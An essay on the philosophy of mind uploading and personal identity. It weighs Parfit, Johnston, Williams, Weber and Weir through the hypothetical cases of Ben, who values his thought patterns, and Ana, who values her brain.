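Parfit has a second argument, which doesn't depend on anyone dividing. He thinks that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and the occurrence of thoughts, experiences and other events. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that they form a copse, you have learned something about the word "copse" and nothing more about the hill. Similarly, once Ben knows what will happen to his cells and his thoughts, the question "Will it be me?" is only about how to describe it. The argument is:

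1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter rationally or morally.
3. So personal identity can't matter in this way, though the facts it consists in may.

Parfit applies this to a case that should worry Ana. He imagines that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. In Case One they perform a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of his brain with replicas. In Case Two they remove all the old cells before inserting any replicas. His brain survives Case One, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but in Case Two he gets a new brain. If survival requires keeping one's brain, he survives Case One and dies in Case Two. Yet he ends up with the same new cells either way, and the only difference is the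 order in which the surgeons work. Parfit doesn't believe that this can matter in itself.

If Ana would pay a fortune for Case One over Case Two, she has to explain why. She can say that her head always contains a living brain in Case One, but for a time does not in Case Two. That is a difference in what happens, not just in how we describe it, but it may seem a small one to pay so much for.

The argument threatens her main wish less. It implies that she should consider the lower-level facts on their own, and one of those facts is that uploading kills her neurons. Ben thinks this doesn't matter in itself, and Ana thinks it does. The three steps don't show which of them is right.

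Parfit makes a small concession to people like her. He imagines that he is partly paralysed and that surgeons could graft his head onto the body of his identical twin, who is dying of a brain disease. He thinks he should accept, whether or not we would call the resulting person Parfit. But he would lose his whole body below the neck, and he says of this, "Perhaps it would not be irrational to regret these facts a little." Ana would regret losing her brain much more, but then she and Parfit disagree about how much regret is appropriate.

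According to Parfit, the philosopher Mark Johnston reversed Parfit's argument. Ben's survival matters, so the lower-level facts matter because together they make up his survival, even if each would be trivial on its own. Johnston also thought Parfit's argument proved too much, since it would imply that nothing matters if everything consists in facts about particles and no fact about a particle matters in itself.

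Parfit replies that he had a closer relation in mind. If we knew all about a person's physical and psychological continuity, and understood the word "person", we could work out whether she was still the same person, but we couldn't work out everything about her from the movements of her particles and a knowledge of English. He also describes a patient who will never regain consciousness. If her beating heart does her no good, he finds it odd to say that it is good after all because it lets us call her "alive".

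This is a fair answer to the point about particles, but Johnston also makes a more general point that doesn't depend on it. Many of the boundaries we live by follow our practical concerns instead of the basic structure of reality. In *Reasons and Reductionism*, Johnston (1992) says that when those concerns withstand criticism, such boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". On this view, Ben doesn't need a soul, or any other deep fact, to justify special concern for his own future. Weir reports that Johnston thinks Ben could reasonably extend this concern to both resulting people if he divided. But Johnston doesn't infer from this bizarre case that identity never matters.

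Johnston later gave self-concern an even larger role. According to the *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, he came to think that a person's pattern of concern helps determine which future interests are his own, much as our responses to a surface help determine whether it is red. On this view, someone who naturally cared about an upload's future as his own might survive uploading, while someone who couldn't care about it that way might not.

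Ana can also use Johnston's defence of ordinary concern. She already cares about her brain, and if such concerns need only withstand criticism, she doesn't owe anyone a deeper justification. So Ben can't use Johnston to defend his own concern and then demand a deeper justification for hers. If he relies on Parfit instead, he can no longer describe what he values as staying alive.

### Two descriptions of one procedure

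Ana's answer might change if her doctor described her options differently. People's judgements about thought patterns also change with the description. In *The Self and the Future*, Bernard Williams (1970) imagines a machine that extracts the information from two people's brains and puts each person's into the other's brain. Afterwards, one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Before the swap, each person must say, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money.

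Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, and it does. The person in that body will remember making this choice and congratulate himself on it. If A had asked for the money to go to his old body, the person in B's body would remember that choice while being tortured, and regret it. Williams tries several other combinations, and they all suggest that A goes where his memories go.

Williams then imagines a captor who tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. The captor adds that by then you will have forgotten the announcement, then that you will have forgotten everything you now remember, and then that you will have false memories of a different past. Finally, he says that these memories will fit the life of another living person, because he will copy them from that person's brain. Williams thinks none of this would comfort you. You can suffer pain whatever you believe about your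 past, so it still makes sense to be afraid. But this story describes only one side of the exchange between A and B. According to Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, Williams claims that imagining the case from the first-person point of view supports the bodily theory, while imagining it from the third-person point of view supports the psychological one.

We can test Ben in a similar way. Tonight a clinic will scan his brain and start running the upload. It will then replace the memories and character in his living brain with a stranger's. Tomorrow a criminal will torture either the upload or the person in Ben's old body, and Ben has to choose which on selfish grounds. If he cares only about his thought patterns, he should choose the person in his old body and not be afraid. If he is frightened whichever he chooses, he probably cares about more than his patterns.

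His fear wouldn't prove that Ana is right. It concerns his old brain because that brain will go on feeling pain, whereas destructive uploading leaves no brain to feel anything. And Ana loves her brain for its own sake, which is different from fearing what she might feel in it.

Some philosophers nevertheless think that a person's rational concern for her own future depends on something physical. Jeff McMahan defends an "embodied mind" theory of identity in *The Ethics of Killing*. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) claims that McMahan's book has revived the belief that self-interested concern requires physical continuity, and argues against him by returning to Williams's cases. Peter Unger, who denied that people could survive having their brain's contents copied, also treats the brain as special.

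If McMahan is right, a destructive scan would preserve Ben's patterns but not the relation that would give him a self-interested reason to look forward to the upload's life. He could still want the patterns to continue for their own sake, as a composer might want people to keep playing her music after she dies. Besides her love for her brain, Ana would have a self-interested reason to choose the operation, and she would have been wrong to assume that an upload could give her everything else she wanted.

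Gäb, in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, argues that neither a continuing brain nor a continuing pattern guarantees what he cares about, which is whether any future experiences will be *his*. He imagines a cable that replaces all your thoughts with his. When he looks at a flower, you have an experience exactly like his, but it is still your experience. Since nobody knows what would make a future experience his, uploading is a gamble, though he would probably take it if he were dying because he would have nothing to lose. Ana, however, could lose her chance of recovering. Parfit would say that Gäb's worry is unfounded, because there is no extra "property of me-ness" that could be present or absent when the upload wakes up.

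### What counts as the same pattern

Suppose Ben decides that he values his thought patterns for their own sake. He still has to decide how exact a copy must be to count. One clinic might preserve everything except a few memories of school. Another might practise what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, in which a very capable AI builds an upload from brain scans, genetic material, videos, the person's writings and other people's descriptions. If the result would convince Ben's sister but has none of the thoughts he kept to himself, he may not know whether it counts.

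Parfit describes a range of such cases. At one end, surgeons leave him as he is. At the other, they destroy him and make a replica of Greta Garbo. In between, they replace more and more of his cells with cells less and less like his own. It is hard to believe that replacing one more cell could determine whether the resulting person is Parfit. Ben can avoid choosing a cutoff by caring less about an upload the less it resembles him, just as Ana can mind each loss of tissue in proportion to its size.

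Ben also has to decide how much his patterns may change over time. Selling a hundred small edits to his mind left him unlike the person who wrote his old diaries, but each edit left him closely connected with who he had just been. He lost nothing if he values an unbroken chain of such connections, but if he values direct connections to the person he was at the start, he lost many of them, and ordinary ageing removes some too. Parfit thinks both kinds of relation matter. Weir points out that anyone who values them has a reason to prefer enhancements that change a person as little as possible. So if Ben also hopes uploading will make him vastly more intelligent, he may have to give up some of what he wanted to preserve.

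If Ben wants there to be at least one upload, a second copy has value to him only if the first might fail. If each copy has an independent one in ten chance of failing, a second raises the chance that at least one will work from 90 to 99 per cent, and a third raises it to 99.9 per cent.

That sounds less sensible when Ben himself is the spare. Suppose a clinic scans him on Monday without harming him, and his upload starts work the same day. On Thursday his doctor tells him he will die that night. The upload has his thought patterns, except for whatever he has learned since Monday. If he only wants somebody to have them, he should be sorry to lose three days of memories and otherwise feel fine. I doubt many people could. He might say he values every copy, including the one in the hospital bed, but then he should want a thousand more, and few people who hope to upload want that.

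He may also care about where a copy comes from. The clinic might lose his scan, and a computer that generates minds at random might happen to produce one exactly like his. If he values only the pattern, he should be as pleased with this mind as with an upload made from the scan. If he objects that it has nothing to do with him, he cares about its history, just as Ana cares about the history of her daughter's drawing.

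Philosophers who favour psychological theories of identity also disagree about how a person's earlier and later mental states must be connected. Weber explains in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that some accept any causal connection, while others require one that runs through a continuing piece of mental hardware, which so far has always been a brain. If Ben agrees with the second group, he has to keep that hardware going to survive, even if he has no affection for it.

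The 2009 survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites also suggests that believing in a psychological theory doesn't settle the matter. About a third of respondents, 34 per cent, favoured a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a view on which identity is a further fact. Their opinions on teletransportation were:

| View of identity | The person survives | The person dies |
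|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |

More than a fifth of those who favoured a psychological view thought a perfect copy made of new matter would not be enough. But the survey didn't ask about uploading, and philosophers may think about these cases very differently from other people.

Ana faces similar decisions about how much tissue she can lose and whether artificial parts count. But a brain is one object in one place, so unless surgeons divide it, she doesn't have to decide how many she wants. She also doesn't value a brain that matches hers by coincidence. In these respects her value is easier to specify than Ben's.

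Ben can reply that his distinctions at least affect somebody's life. An upload that has forgotten his school friends will think and act differently from one that remembers them, while Ana might never notice whether her brain is 49 or 51 per cent silicon. That is an advantage if the only differences worth caring about are those that affect someone's thoughts or actions. But if Ben would reject the randomly generated mind, he doesn't believe this either, because that mind would live exactly as his upload would have.

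### Whether speed makes a difference

Many people who are nervous about a destructive scan feel better about replacing the brain slowly. Chalmers gives an argument for each reaction. Suppose technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the resulting upload. It is natural to say that the man with the original brain is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if the upload isn't Dave while the brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make it Dave. Now suppose Dave chooses gradual replacement instead. He seems to survive each step, so he should survive them all. And if he would survive the process over years, he should survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and perhaps all at once. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about instant uploading, so at least one must be wrong.

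Weir thinks the second does. He believes he could survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's silicon circuits do the same job as the neurons they replace. But saying that this is enough to keep Dave in existence assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that gradual replacement and scanning must have the same result. Weber reconstructs their argument, which uses instant replacement as an intermediate case. In an instant replacement, engineers replace all of Ben's neurons with artificial ones in a single moment. In a scan, they scan his brain, destroy it, and build an identical artificial brain somewhere else. The main difference is how far the new neurons are from the old ones. Even in a replacement they are some microns away, and it would be strange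 if Ben survived at every distance up to some exact limit, such as 93.264 centimetres, and died at anything greater.

Wiley and Koene then vary the speed of the replacement. At a thousand neurons a second, it would take about a thousand days. The engineers could work faster and faster until they replaced everything at once, and there seems to be no speed at which Ben would suddenly stop surviving. So if he would survive slow replacement, he would also survive instant replacement, and therefore the scan.

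Weber answers that the speed of replacement matters even for ordinary objects. A tree survives losing its leaves and growing new ones, but if all its cells were destroyed and replaced in an instant, the result would be a different tree. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. A new part belongs to the thing only after it has worked alongside the old parts for a while. It then counts as an old part and helps cause the thing's later states.

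Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If engineers replace *r* parts per unit of time, then once the process is under way there are always 3*r* parts that are still new. The share of the next state that old parts cause is therefore

(100 − 3*r*) / 100

If the engineers replace one of the 100 parts at a time, the old parts cause 97 per cent of the brain's next state. The share falls to 85 per cent if they replace five at a time and 70 per cent if they replace ten. It is zero if they replace all 100 at once, because no old parts remain to cause the next state, and it is also zero for scanning. Weber concludes that gradual replacement turns one continuing brain from neurons into silicon, while the other two methods destroy one brain and start another. On the widely held view that a person lasts as long as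 her working brain does, she survives only the gradual method.

This answers the claim that speed can't matter, but the problem of cut-offs remains. The share falls smoothly as the work speeds up, so there must be either a level at which the person stops surviving or a range in which it is unclear whether she does. Weber accepts this and points out that we already have to say the same about trees. Ben also can't use the model to work out how slowly the engineers should work, because that depends on how long an artificial neuron takes to become part of his brain. They need years if it takes a month, but they might finish within hours if it takes a millisecond.

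Ben may not need to settle this. If both methods would leave him with an artificial brain that had exactly his thought patterns, and he values only those patterns, he has no reason to pay extra for the gradual one. Weber would rather have the gradual one and doesn't think this preference is irrational. But it is a preference for keeping one piece of hardware going, so someone who shares it is closer to Ana than to Ben, even if he doesn't mind what the hardware is made of. Parfit would object, as he did with the two ways of replacing brain cells, that even if only the gradual method preserves the person, the difference between the methods isn't important enough to be the difference between life and death.

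### The transhumanists' dilemma

Weir thinks that many people who hope to upload have confused wanting their patterns to continue with wanting to live. He is criticising transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome disease, ageing and death. They usually say that we should want to upload because we will escape death and enjoy a much better life. They argue that the upload would be us because a person is just a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which uploading preserves.

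If Parfit is right, we can't consistently claim both that our ordinary dread of death makes sense and that preserving our thought patterns guarantees our survival. On his view, the dread makes sense only if identity is something deeper than a pattern, and in that case we might not survive even if the pattern does. Weir calls relying on both claims a kind of "philosophical bait-and-switch".

A transhumanist could keep the claim that people are patterns and deny that this makes survival less important. An analogy from the philosopher Ernest Sosa supports this reply. Someone who values cubes and then discovers that cubes just are solids with six square faces should keep valuing cubes, and so should start valuing solids with six square faces. Weir offers a different analogy. Someone who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may quite reasonably lose interest in it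 when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

Which analogy fits Ben depends on why he wanted to survive. If he cared about his future because he thought he had an indivisible soul, he is like the owner of the amethyst. If he never believed in souls and cared about his future anyway, he is more like the man with the cubes, and Weir hasn't shown that Ben should care less.

Another option is to accept that identity is something deeper and argue that uploading preserves it anyway, but nobody knows how to check this. If identity depends on a soul, or on some further fact we can't detect, then even with a perfect scan we couldn't tell whether uploading had preserved it, and the safest policy is to change as little as possible.

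Ben can avoid the dilemma by saying that he wants his thought patterns to continue for their own sake, whether or not the upload is him. But then his friends were wrong to think that he simply wanted to stay alive, and he can't use the appeal of staying alive to defend what he wants. Weir says that he sees no attraction in leaving digital replicas behind if none of them is him, and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. Weir might ask Ben what is so good about there being somebody who has Ben's shyness, his memories of a dull childhood and his habit of losing his keys. Ben may only be able to answer that they are his thoughts, much as Ana could only say that it is her brain.
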